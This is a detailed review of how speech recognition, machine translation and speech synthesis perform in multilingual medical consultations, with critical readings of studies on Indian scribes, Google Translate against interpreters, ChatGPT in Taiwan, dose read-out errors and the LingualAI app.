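They first searched for collections of medical conversations to use as a test. Only one of the 13 they list has recordings of real Indian consultations. It is the set of 162 psychiatric interviews that Kumar and colleagues used for their audit, and it is not public. The rest are simulated consultations, exchanges from online medical forums or, in one case, recordings of unstated origin.

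Jaiswal and colleagues then compared three collections of simulated consultations, using a language model to classify what the speakers were doing. In the two Western collections, the doctor spoke about twice as many words as the patient, about a fifth of the doctor's turns were directive (orders or closed questions without an explanation), and almost nobody interrupted. In the Indian collection, from the company Eka Care, the patient spoke slightly more than the doctor, 62% of the doctor's turns were directive, and 12% of turns contained an interruption. The comparison shows that translating an American test into Hindi would leave out features that make a scribe's work harder, although one company's simulated consultations can't represent all of India, as they partly acknowledge.

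Relatives can also make it harder for the scribe to attribute statements correctly. Family members in India often describe the symptoms and negotiate with the doctor, so the scribe has a third speaker to identify even without an interpreter. If a patient's daughter says "no fever since Monday", the scribe has to determine whether she means her mother or herself. If the patient and doctor share no language, the daughter may also be interpreting, and the scribe has to separate her own account from what she translates for her mother.

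The doctor has little time to correct these errors. Jaiswal and colleagues cite an average consultation of about two minutes in Indian government hospitals, where one doctor may see more than 200 outpatients a day. A doctor who spent 30 seconds checking each of 200 notes would need an extra hour and 40 minutes.

Finally, the researchers interviewed senior staff at four organisations that build or deploy scribes. One reported that about 2,500 hospitals and clinics used its product, and another reported 1,100. Each organisation had its own private test data and measures of success. One counted errors in important keywords, another mainly tracked cost and speed, and a third had clinicians rate the output and recorded their edits. The fourth had tried using a language model as the judge and found that it missed doses and drug names. A hospital can't compare two products if one company reports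 keyword errors and the other reports processing time.

Jaiswal and colleagues want a shared test based on real consultations. Hospitals would contribute recordings under common rules, and only controlled parts would be released. Generated conversations are easier to obtain, but a companion study found problems with them. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compared real, acted and computer-generated consultations from India and the United States. The generated Indian ones drifted towards American patterns, with doctors who explained too much and patients who answered every question with the same confidence. The language model also used less code-switching when the conversations were based on a clinical note, and code-switching is one of the things a multilingual scribe most needs to be tested on.

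### Diagnostic safety in five languages

Other software may use the note for later decisions, and how well that software performs can depend on the language of the text. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, also a preprint from May 2026, tested language models, including some that read images, in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. The models answered health questions, wrote radiology reports, diagnosed glaucoma and predicted which intensive care patients would need a breathing tube put back in. The table shows how performance fell from high-resource to low-resource languages.

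| Task | Measure | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | HealthBench score | 0.374 | 0.318 |
| Radiology reports | Macro-F1 | 0.294 | 0.215–0.242 |
| Glaucoma | Accuracy | 50.7% | 32.7% |
| Intensive care | Patient measurements recovered | 100% | 48.5% |

Macro-F1 falls with both missed and false findings, weights every type of finding equally, and is 1 for a perfect set of reports. The drop in radiology was consistent with models leaving out abnormalities, which is hard to notice in a fluent report. The models' own confidence was little help in detecting the errors, scoring between 0.41 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Routing the task through another language, which the preprint calls a back-translation pivot, consistently restored performance.

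These four tasks used text, images and patient data, so they didn't test speech recognition. In another part of the study, closer to a scribe's work, physicians reviewed 150 records from 50 dialogues. The abstract doesn't specify whether the dialogues were spoken or typed. The physicians edited 98.7% of the records. The score for how much they changed was 51.0% when the model worked directly in Chinese, 50.7% when it went through English and 59.0% when it went through Thai. The overall score of 53.6% is the average of these three, so each dialogue probably produced one record by each route. Going through English barely reduced the editing compared with working directly in Chinese, perhaps because models already handle Chinese well. Without records written by doctors for comparison, it is hard to know how many edits corrected dangerous mistakes and how many were matters of style.

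Not every study finds such a gap. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o and a medical model, Meditron3-70B, on 4,917 cases and found similar results across ten languages. But a program generated the case descriptions from templates and professionally standardised terms, so they lack the vague and colloquial wording that patients use. Most of the ten languages are also widely used European or Asian languages with plenty of training text.

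The accuracy of answers depends on the model as well as the language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) scored models' answers in English and Hausa against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines, on a scale where 2 is correct and −1 is actively harmful. Models small enough to run locally averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading large model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the two Hausa-speaking raters judged none of its answers harmful. The raters agreed well on correctness but at first poorly on harm (kappa 0.22), so the drop in correctness is better established than the absence of harmful answers.

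## Google Translate's voice mode compared with trained interpreters

Free clinics that treat refugees and immigrants often can't afford interpreters, and many of their staff use Google Translate on a phone. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, tested how well the app's voice mode conveys what doctors say in ordinary visits. The app made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the passages, compared with 4.8% for trained interpreters. The gap is probably real, but several faults in the study make the size of the gap uncertain.

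### Fourteen passages in six languages

The researchers took 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of outpatient visits. They kept the doctors' "ah"s, restarts and run-on sentences. In one passage, a doctor goes through the possible causes of a painful leg in more than 100 words without a full stop.

In early 2026, an investigator read every passage aloud into the app on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters, apparently one per language, interpreted the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated all 168 results back into English (back-translation). Researchers compared each result with the doctor's words and marked it correct, partially wrong or totally wrong. A clinician with 25 years' experience then reviewed the passages with errors and decided which errors were clinically significant,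 without knowing the language or whether the app or an interpreter had produced them.

The table shows how many of the 14 passages in each language had errors.

| Language | App: wording | App: clinically significant | Interpreter: wording | Interpreter: clinically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Arabic | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
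| Burmese | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Swahili | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All (84 passages) | 28 | 28 | 17 | 4 |

The app made a clinically significant error in 14.3% of long passages in Spanish and Vietnamese combined and 42.9% in the other four languages, where the rate ranged from 29% in Amharic to 57% in Burmese. At the overall rate, if a doctor spoke 1,000 words through the app, about four passages would contain a clinically significant error.

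Some errors did little harm. When "cyst" came back as "swelling", the clinician accepted it because a cyst behind the knee is a kind of swelling. Another doctor wanted to check for autoimmune disease and described it as the body attacking itself. This came back as laboratory tests for "self-prevention", so the patient would not have known what the tests were for.

### A medicine for every morning

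In one error, the phrase "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The published example doesn't name the medicine, but the wording suits a preventive headache drug, which patients have to take regularly for it to work.

The original sets a schedule and rules out an exception, while the version that came back has a condition and no clear schedule. Suppose the doctor wants seven doses a week and the patient has headaches on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A patient who understands "if you don't have a headache" as the condition will skip those days and take only four doses. If "every morning" describes the headaches instead, a patient who wakes with one every day will conclude that the medicine is not for them. The patient who most needs the drug could therefore take none, though Feinberg and colleagues overstate the difference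 slightly when they call the two versions direct opposites.

At the next visit, the headaches will be no better, and the doctor may raise the dose of a drug that the patient has barely taken, or switch to another. Taking some drugs irregularly is also risky. For example, suddenly stopping propranolol, which doctors prescribe to prevent migraine, can be dangerous for patients with heart disease.

Dropping one small word can cause this error. In Swahili, "if" is *kama* and "even if" is *hata kama*, so losing *hata* leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. The paper doesn't specify the language in which this error occurred. Asking "Do you understand?" would not reveal the mistake, because the patient has understood the mistranslated instruction. A better question is which mornings next week the patient will take the medicine.

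### Errors from the test itself

The translator who put the phrase back into English could also have lost the "even". Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, point out that back-translation mixes the errors of both steps and can hide some from the first. Only 4.8% of the interpreters' passages came back with a clinically significant error, including any that the back-translators added. Unless the back-translators also repaired many of the interpreters' mistakes, they damaged at most about 5% of good passages, far too few to explain the app's 33.3%. This assumes that the back-translators did equally well with both sets, although garbled machine output is harder to translate than clear speech.

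The argument fails for Amharic. The interpreter made clinically significant errors in three passages and the app in four, and the interpreter made more wording errors than the app. Feinberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the individual interpreter and the back-translation. A weak back-translator would have added errors to both versions, so the study can't show which was better in Amharic. Excluding Amharic, the app made clinically significant errors in 34% of passages (24 of 70) and the interpreters in 1.4% (1 of 70).

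Back-translation also favours literal translation. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, had language models translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back, then scored how closely the meaning matched the original. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the same test, and Claude Opus 4.5's translations averaged 0.987. The higher score doesn't prove that Claude translated better than the professionals, because a translation that follows the English closely usually comes back with fewer changes than one that reads naturally.

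Interpreters are at the same disadvantage when researchers count only words "translated exactly as spoken" as correct, as Feinberg and colleagues did. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, argue against counting errors without their context. Their example is church interpreters who added linking words, which one researcher counted as errors and another saw as help for the listener. The strict counting may be why the trained interpreters had wording errors in 17 passages but clinically significant errors in only four.

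The Burmese and Swahili figures have a different problem. The clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as partially or totally wrong, so clinically significant errors shouldn't outnumber wording errors. Yet the app has eight clinically significant errors and four wording errors in Burmese, and seven and five in Swahili. Perhaps the wording column counts only totally wrong passages, and the clinician judged some partially wrong ones to be clinically significant too. But the researchers had defined a partial error as one that did not fundamentally alter the clinical meaning. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

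One researcher marked the app's passages and another marked the interpreters', so some of the gap could come from one marking more strictly than the other. Both had first marked the same 20 passages independently and disagreed on four, which the lead researcher settled. That is 80% agreement, but the reported kappa is 0.85, and ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. They may have used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-misses.

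The abstract and the main text also report different test statistics. The test in the main text, McNemar's, uses only the passages that one side got wrong and the other got right:

χ² = (x − y)² / (x + y)

Here *x* is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and *y* is the number that only the interpreter got wrong. For clinically significant errors, the difference is 24 and the main text reports a value of 24.00, so *x* is 24 and *y* is 0. The app therefore also failed on every passage where an interpreter made a clinically significant error. The abstract's value of 45.07 is impossible because a difference of 24 can't produce a value above 24. Its value for wording errors, 19.78, is impossible for the same reason, but the main text's value of 7.12 fits the table.

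Correcting the abstract doesn't change the conclusion, but even the corrected values overstate the certainty. They were calculated as if the 84 pairs were independent, when there are only 14 different passages. If the app fails on a tangled sentence in Arabic, it may well fail on the same sentence in Burmese.

The app and the interpreters also worked from different speech. One investigator read the passages to the app, probably more clearly than a doctor talks during an examination. The interpreters heard the doctors' own intonation, which helps to show where one thought ends and the next begins, but they couldn't ask a doctor to explain. It is hard to know whether these differences favored the app or the interpreters. Passages of up to 140 words were also a severe test for the app, since a careful doctor would speak to it in shorter turns.

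All the interpreters had completed a four-week course, but none had national certification. A free clinic may not have interpreters with even this much training. In the 2012 study by Flores, ad hoc interpreters made many more dangerous errors than well-trained professionals. Feinberg and colleagues did not compare the app with a patient's relative or with no interpreter at all.

### ChatGPT, Google Translate and UD Talk in Taiwan

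A large language model can use the rest of the conversation to make sense of a broken sentence. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, using recordings of 20 outpatient consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, ten with a heart specialist and ten with a lung specialist. The recordings contain 2,450 utterances by doctors, patients, relatives and staff.

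The researchers transcribed the recordings and gave the text to Google Translate and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model). They also told ChatGPT who was speaking and which clinic the conversation came from. Only UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that translates mainly with Google's technology, received speech, which came from a research assistant reading the transcripts aloud. The study therefore mostly tests how well these systems translate spoken language that someone else has already transcribed correctly.

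Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 translated utterances from 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, and the other two scored 2. Fourteen Japanese speakers rated their satisfaction with 25 utterances, with the same medians according to the text. (The table gives ChatGPT's 5 to UD Talk, almost certainly by mistake, since ten of the 14 said they would recommend ChatGPT.)

An investigator chose the 40 utterances after seeing the translations and left out any that all three systems had translated identically. These 40 make up less than 2% of the total and may be unusually difficult, so Google Translate's score of 2 doesn't describe its average performance. UD Talk and Google Translate produced identical Japanese for 87% of all the utterances. UD Talk must therefore have recognised most of the assistant's speech correctly, and most of its errors probably came from translation.

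One of the errors began with a relative's false start. The relative said in Chinese that the patient's "kidney index" (a test result) was very bad and that he really could not have any more injections. But the relative first said only *zhǐ*, which begins the word for "index" but means "finger" on its own. Google Translate and UD Talk translated this as saying that the patient's finger and "kidney index finger" were in a bad state. ChatGPT's translation correctly referred to kidney function.

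However, ChatGPT also wrote that someone had told them injections were out of the question. The Chinese doesn't mention being told. A Japanese doctor might think another doctor had advised against injections and withhold one, when this may only have been the relative's opinion. Chao and colleagues present this translation as the correct one and don't mention the addition. Nothing in ChatGPT's sentence looks wrong, so a doctor has less reason to ask again than with "kidney index finger", which is plainly nonsense.

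In another example, a patient worried that their head felt *zhàngzhàng de*. Google Translate and UD Talk translated this as physically swollen, and ChatGPT translated it as foggy. The study's expert commentary favors ChatGPT's version. But the Chinese phrase usually describes fullness or pressure, which a doctor might investigate differently from foggy thinking.

### Three apps tested in both directions

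Feinberg and colleagues tested only doctors' speech, although a diagnosis depends just as much on what the patient says. Lee, Khoong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication*, tested both directions with Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and an Apple app that they call iTranslate. They wrote 105 short phrases for staff and 105 for patients, typical of conversations before and after an operation. Native speakers recorded the staff's phrases in English and the patients' in Spanish and Mandarin. In February 2021, the researchers played the recordings to the apps and to professional interpreters.

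Bilingual assessors scored each result for accuracy, fluency, meaning and clinical risk, with 16 points out of 20 counting as acceptable.

| Direction | Range across the three apps | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 68–84% | 100% |
| English to Mandarin | 62–76% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 37–41% | 100% |
| Mandarin to English | 36–39% | 100% |

This was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the standard by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here 15 percentage points. Since the interpreters scored 100%, an app's confidence interval had to lie entirely above 85%. Google Translate came closest when translating from English to Spanish, at 84% with an interval from 77% to 91%, but no app passed in either direction. Lee and colleagues advised clinicians not to use any of the three apps until they improved.

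If errors in the two directions are independent, Google Translate's rates for Spanish imply about a 34% chance (0.84 × 0.41) that it translates both a question and its answer acceptably.

One patient asked whether they had needed a blood transfusion during surgery, which came out as "During the operation, I was not mathematically". Another asked why a machine kept beeping, and the app produced a statement beginning "Because", since *por qué* ("why") and *porque* ("because") sound nearly the same. From English to Spanish, "IV fluids" became *líquidos de hiedra*, or ivy fluids. An app also transcribed "bag" as "back", producing a question about whether the patient had any medicine in their back.

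Lee and colleagues suspect that the apps recognised English speech better than Spanish or Mandarin, which would explain why patients' phrases fared much worse. The tested versions are now more than five years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The assessors could also tell the human voices from the synthetic ones, which may have influenced their scores. However, *Beyond translation*, a review, cites an earlier systematic review that also found higher error rates for translation into English, as well as for longer discussions and non-European languages. If this pattern still holds, Google Translate's 33.3% error rate applies to the easier direction, from English into the patient's language.

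### What happened in Geneva

In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) studied real patients speaking for themselves. Doctors, nurses and other staff at Geneva University Hospitals used Microsoft Translator's voice mode in 52 consultations across 13 languages. The staff chose which visits to use it for and avoided those likely to be emotional.

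The staff felt they had understood the patient sufficiently in 30 of 34 visits in European languages (88%) but only 7 of 18 in other languages (39%). Even so, they said they had achieved their goals in 11 of those 18. So in at least four visits, they reported achieving their goals without feeling they had understood the patient sufficiently. Nobody checked the translations, so there may have been further misunderstandings that neither side noticed.

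The app made errors when speakers hesitated, stuttered or marked a question only by intonation. For example, it turned "You don't have hypertension?" into a statement. It wrote "one, two, three" as 123. It also had trouble with Maghrebi Arabic, a group of North African dialects, and with a Spanish speaker who used the French word *rendez-vous* for an appointment. In *Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations*, a study with Bangladeshi communities in Birmingham, one woman feared that her dialect word for a symptom would not translate properly into English.

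Speakers in Geneva often noticed errors because the listener frowned or laughed, and they then rephrased. Neither Feinberg's nor Lee's test allowed for this, so both may overstate how many errors would go uncorrected in a real conversation. But a patient has no reason to react to an error that sounds plausible, such as "If you don't have a headache every morning."

Most of the patients who gave an opinion liked the app. A man with prostate problems said he would find it easier to discuss his symptoms through the app, and a woman who was hard of hearing was glad she could read the translations. However, staff often forgot to ask patients for their opinions, possibly more often after difficult visits.

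### Idioms for symptoms

Patients also describe illness in phrases that change meaning when translated word for word. Doctors call some of these phrases "idioms of distress". *Impact of the increased asylum seeker population*, an evaluation of a British mental health crisis service, gives the English example "a weight on my shoulders", which refers to worry. Clinicians and interpreters in *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers* reported that idioms and indirect speech were especially hard for translation tools.

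Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, used 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India to test whether translation preserved mood. Each phrase answered a question about mood and belonged to one of four states: depression, two kinds of mania, or a normal mood. A program sorted the English translations into four groups by similarity of meaning. A phrase that had lost its mood in translation would probably land in the wrong group.

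When bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases, 81% were placed in the right group, compared with 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, the psychiatrists scored 0.62, Gemini 0.60, and two systems from Sarvam only about 0.11. The choice of software clearly matters, and a good language model can come close to specialists on this task.

But the task was easier than a consultation. People typed the phrases, so the task didn't test speech recognition, and most contributors said they were mental health professionals recalling what patients say. Many of the phrases are plain statements, such as the Hindi for "my mood is bad". Sorting them into four moods doesn't require a translation good enough to guide treatment.

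Some of the phrases could mislead a doctor. The Kannada *thale tumba bisi agutte* literally means that the speaker's head gets very hot, which might lead a doctor to look for a fever. The psychiatrists translated it as "I get very worked up". They translated a Tamil phrase for depression as "My heart hurts so much". The word translated as "heart", *manasu*, refers to the mind or feelings and not the organ, but a doctor reading the English might ask about angina.

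The opposite error could be more dangerous. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested Gemini on written sentences in Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. A sentence expressing great concern about chest pain became "My heart is aching and I am very troubled", which an English-speaking doctor could easily mistake for grief. A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?", though that sounds odd enough for someone to ask again.

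*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) gives a subtler, hypothetical example. A patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, and the software translates it as "discomfort", whereas "pressure" would have alarmed the doctor. Lopez Vera argues that an interpreter would ask the patient what the phrase meant, but the software doesn't indicate that its translation may be wrong.

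In *When Distress Goes Unseen*, Pena-Díaz and García Santiago (2026) examined interpreted consultations outside mental health care. Physical symptoms generally came through in recognisable form, but some patients' explicit expressions of distress were softer in the interpreted version, or nobody followed them up. The study was too small and exploratory to show how often this happens.

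## LingualAI and the quality of synthetic speech

A patient using a spoken translation app hears only the output of its last step, a synthetic voice. In a 2026 test, UTHealth Houston's app LingualAI conveyed meaning nearly as well as certified interpreters but did much worse on how its speech sounded. A poor voice is often only unpleasant, but it can also change the dose a patient hears or make a question sound like a statement, even when the translated text is correct.

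### Reading a dose aloud

Speech synthesis starts with text normalisation, which rewrites numbers, dates and abbreviations as words. A recogniser usually writes a spoken "five hundred milligrams" as "500 mg", so the synthesiser has to expand it again. The right expansion depends on context, and *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) uses the example of "1/4". On a medicine schedule, this could mean a quarter of a tablet, 4 January to an American or 1 April to a Spaniard. "1,000 mg" is also risky if the translation keeps the American comma. Spain uses a comma for decimals, so a Spanish voice might read a gram as one milligram.

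Neural networks get few examples of expansion to learn from, because most words need none. In the English data for *Text normalization using memory augmented neural networks* (2018), 92.5% of words stayed the same. The paper gives "100 KG" read as "hundred kilobytes" as a typical silly error. *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016) found that neural networks sometimes put the wrong number or unit in a well-formed phrase. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, call these unrecoverable errors. If the text has 15 mg and the voice reads "fifty milligrams", nothing in the audio will alert the patient.

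*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), which describes a speech model from Alibaba, tested six systems on 1,375 Chinese and English expressions that are hard to read aloud. In English, the best score was 78.7% for numbers, dates and times, 63.3% for abbreviations and 45.1% for formulas, units and symbols. The test included items such as "VII" and a thermodynamic equation, so "500 mg" should be easier. Still, doses consist of numbers and units, and every system made many errors in both categories.

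Researchers disagree about when language models overcame the problem. *A Chat About Boring Problems* reported in 2023 that the models hardly ever made unrecoverable errors. Li and Sproat reply that the best model of the time only matched a good set of handwritten rules and still made some unrecoverable errors. They invented six languages with different rules for naming numbers, so that no model could have seen them in training. They gave the models about 45 examples of each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did badly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, read 500 new numbers in each language, and its only errors were ones that Li and Sproat traced to bugs in their own set-up.

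That test covered whole numbers up to 999,999 but no decimals, fractions or units. A developer could have a large model expand the text before synthesis, but this would add delay, and the extra model can also make mistakes. In *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini expanded the text and often spelled out abbreviations that people say as single words.

### Pronunciation, rhythm and sound

Next, the synthesiser works out which sounds the letters stand for, using a dictionary, rules or a neural network. Drug names are hard at this step too. The synthesiser may pronounce an international name in a Vietnamese sentence with Vietnamese sounds, English sounds or a mixture. People confuse hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, even when a pharmacist says the names clearly. One wrong vowel could make that confusion more likely.

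Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech*, tested three synthesisers in Thai, Vietnamese, Swahili and Indonesian. One test sentence asks someone to come for an examination on 12 January 2026 at 09:30. Numbers, names, long sentences and foreign words exposed failures that ordinary short sentences did not, and each system had different weaknesses. They also devised a score that estimates from the text alone how likely the speech is to go wrong. The score rose with missing or altered content and with abnormal length, but did little to predict speech in the wrong language. An app could use such a score to decide when to show a dose on the screen as well as speak it.

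The synthesiser then sets the rhythm and intonation, together called prosody. A pause in the wrong place can change a dose. With a pause after "two", "two fifty-milligram tablets" come to 100 mg, but without it, the phrase can mean tablets of 250 mg each. If the pitch falls at the end of *¿Tiene fiebre?*, the patient hears a statement instead of the doctor's question.

Intonation is also hard to test, because listeners disagree about it. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), people judged whether recordings had particular faults. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for the placement of pauses but 0.47 for intonation.

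Finally, the program produces the sound. In one common design, a network predicts the energy at each frequency over time, and a second program called a vocoder turns this into audio. Many newer systems instead generate short units of sound one after another, much as a language model generates words. These systems can skip or repeat text, especially in long passages. In the Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS tests, the synthesiser CosyVoice3 had a word error rate of 7% on English passages of about 250 words and 39% on passages of about 450. VoxCPM2 had a rate of about 3% on the longest passages. A clinic can reduce this risk by having the app speak a few sentences at a time.

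### Languages with few voices

A synthesiser needs many hours of clear speech with matching text, preferably from one speaker or a few labelled ones. For many languages, the largest such source is a recording of the Bible. Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) prepared 3,469 hours of Bible readings in 37 languages for *OpenBibleTTS*, with about 64 to 128 hours for each language. The open systems that they trained from scratch got much worse on text from outside the Bible, as would be expected, since the Bible lacks words such as "milligram" and "metformin". Listeners rated Google's Gemini voice highest in most of the languages they evaluated, but models trained on a single language were the easiest to understand, and listeners preferred them in several African languages.

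The choice of commercial voices is also narrow. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) could verify only two for Pashto, one male and one female, both from Microsoft, and notes that few providers support languages beyond the 20 to 30 largest. The same shortage limits live translation. GPT-Realtime-Translate, which OpenAI released in May 2026, translates speech from more than 70 languages but into only 13, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). A patient could therefore describe a symptom in a language that the system can't use for the doctor's reply.

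Even when a language has a synthetic voice, the voice may be poor. For *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), native speakers rated synthetic voices in ten African languages on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 4.12 for Swahili, 3.76 for Somali and 3.38 for Kipsigis, which is spoken in Kenya. Only five people rated each language, so small differences between scores mean little.

Speech synthesisers that support many languages do not necessarily speak them all well. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* compared synthesisers on 48 phrases in 22 languages by transcribing their speech with a recogniser and counting wrong characters. OmniVoice, which covers 646 languages, had a median error rate of 1.8% but an average of 34.9%, so some of its output must have been unusable. ToucanTTS, which covers 7,233 languages, did not come first in any language tested. The testers' own model performed best. These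 scores also include the recogniser's mistakes, which are more frequent in low-resource languages, and some faults go uncounted because the recogniser transcribes a mispronounced word as the correct one.

### LingualAI against certified interpreters

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with certified medical interpreters in May 2026. LingualAI adds a step to the usual chain by refining the transcript before translation, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary. This step can repair a misheard drug name, but it can also make wrong corrections like those language models made when used as proofreaders.

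The researchers wrote scripts for three ear, nose and throat consultations, with 18 lines for clinicians in English and 15 for patients in Spanish. Two pairs of native speakers recorded each script. LingualAI translated the recordings, and two certified interpreters translated the same lines. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the audio from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, without being told which clips came from the app. Eight rated the first consultation, seven the second and only four the third, because the work was long and tiring.

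Like Lee and colleagues in their study of three apps, Singh and colleagues used a non-inferiority test. They set the margin at 0.30 points, partly because the bilingual clinicians thought a shift of that size would begin to affect their confidence. LingualAI passes on a quality only if the upper end of the plausible range for its shortfall lies below 0.30. That upper end is

U = average gap + t × standard error

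The gap is the interpreters' rating minus LingualAI's, and *t* is about 1.69 for the 38 pairs of ratings in the analysis. LingualAI passes on adequacy of meaning, where the published figures imply a standard error of 0.060, so U = 0.125 + 1.69 × 0.060 = 0.23. It fails on clarity, where U = 0.504 + 1.69 × 0.127 = 0.72.

| Quality | Average gap | Upper bound | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
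| Adequacy of meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Prosody | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

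Although the app passed on meaning, the interpreters scored slightly higher (4.82 against 4.70), and a difference this large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.024 in an ordinary paired test). Singh and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the result "semantic equivalence". The app failed on vocabulary and grammar because the data are too imprecise to rule out gaps larger than the 0.30 margin, although the average gaps are smaller than that. It was clearly worse on fluency, where the range for its shortfall in the researchers' second analysis was 0.97 to 1.31, well beyond the margin.

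The article's results section lists clarity as one of three primary outcomes, but its methods section groups it with the voice-related outcomes. LingualAI passed two of three primary tests if clarity counts as primary, and both of the remaining two if it doesn't. Either way, an accurate translation is useful only if the patient can make out the words.

### How far to trust the ratings

UTHealth Houston built the app and ran the study. To their credit, the researchers set the margin in advance and published the failures as well as the passes, but they also chose the scripts, the specialty and the recording conditions. Native speakers reading scripted lines are easy for a speech recogniser to transcribe, so the study provides little evidence of how well the app would work for a hoarse patient in a noisy clinic.

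The raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.31), partly because most ratings were 5 and so varied little. Singh and colleagues also held no training session in which the raters could compare standards. When raters give nearly everything a 5, a non-inferiority test is easier to pass because the ratings hide real differences.

The raters could probably tell which voice was synthetic. Singh and colleagues argue that this would have lowered LingualAI's scores, making its passes more convincing. That is plausible for fluency, but the effect on scores for meaning could have gone either way, since a rater who hoped the project would succeed might have been generous.

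The table probably also understates the uncertainty. The 38 pairs seem to be 19 sets of ratings (8 + 7 + 4) in two directions, and they came from nine people. Because the raters were anonymous, the analysis could not link one person's ratings across consultations and treated them as independent. But the standard error for meaning would have to grow by about 70% before LingualAI failed, so this flaw alone probably doesn't overturn the result. With a stricter margin of 0.20, applied to the first two consultations, only terminology passed.

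The use of averages is a bigger weakness for safety. Suppose LingualAI matched the interpreters on 32 lines and got one completely wrong, scoring 1 for meaning where the interpreters scored 4.82. The average gap would be 3.82 / 33 = 0.12, almost exactly what the study found. LingualAI would still pass, even if it had told the patient in that line to take a medicine the doctor had stopped. Singh and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors concerned delivery, and nothing suggests that such an error occurred, but their test could not have detected one. Feinberg and colleagues used a more suitable measure for Google Translate when they counted passages with clinically significant errors.

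Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a rule that would deal with this. Clinicians would list critical failures before the test, and good scores elsewhere could not offset any of them. In a hypothetical example, a Somali-language system for following up patients after surgery does well on average but misses a warning sign, and this alone could stop a hospital from using it. The framework is untested. It also needs far more than 33 lines, because a failure that occurs once in 200 lines has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a 33-line test.

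### Ten seconds and four cents

LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate a message. People usually leave less than a second between turns, so Singh and colleagues' description of this delay as within "the typical conversational pause window" is hard to accept. At 9.7 seconds each, the 33 lines would take more than five minutes to translate, and a question and its answer would add nearly 20 seconds of delay. The silence may be shorter if timing started when the speaker began talking, which is unclear from the article. Interpreters also take time because they repeat everything, but they can usually start as soon as the speaker stops.

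Systems that translate while a person is still talking can be faster. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) measured delays of 5.3 seconds into Chinese and 9.4 seconds into Japanese for Seed LiveInterpret 2.0. SeamlessStreaming had a delay of 2.4 seconds into Japanese but translated less accurately. A newer model, described in *Babelfish* (2026), lagged by 1.5 to 2.2 seconds between English and Chinese, not counting computing time. Translating sooner is risky in medicine because the words that change a sentence's meaning can come last. A system that has already said "take this every morning" cannot retract it when the doctor adds "starting next week".

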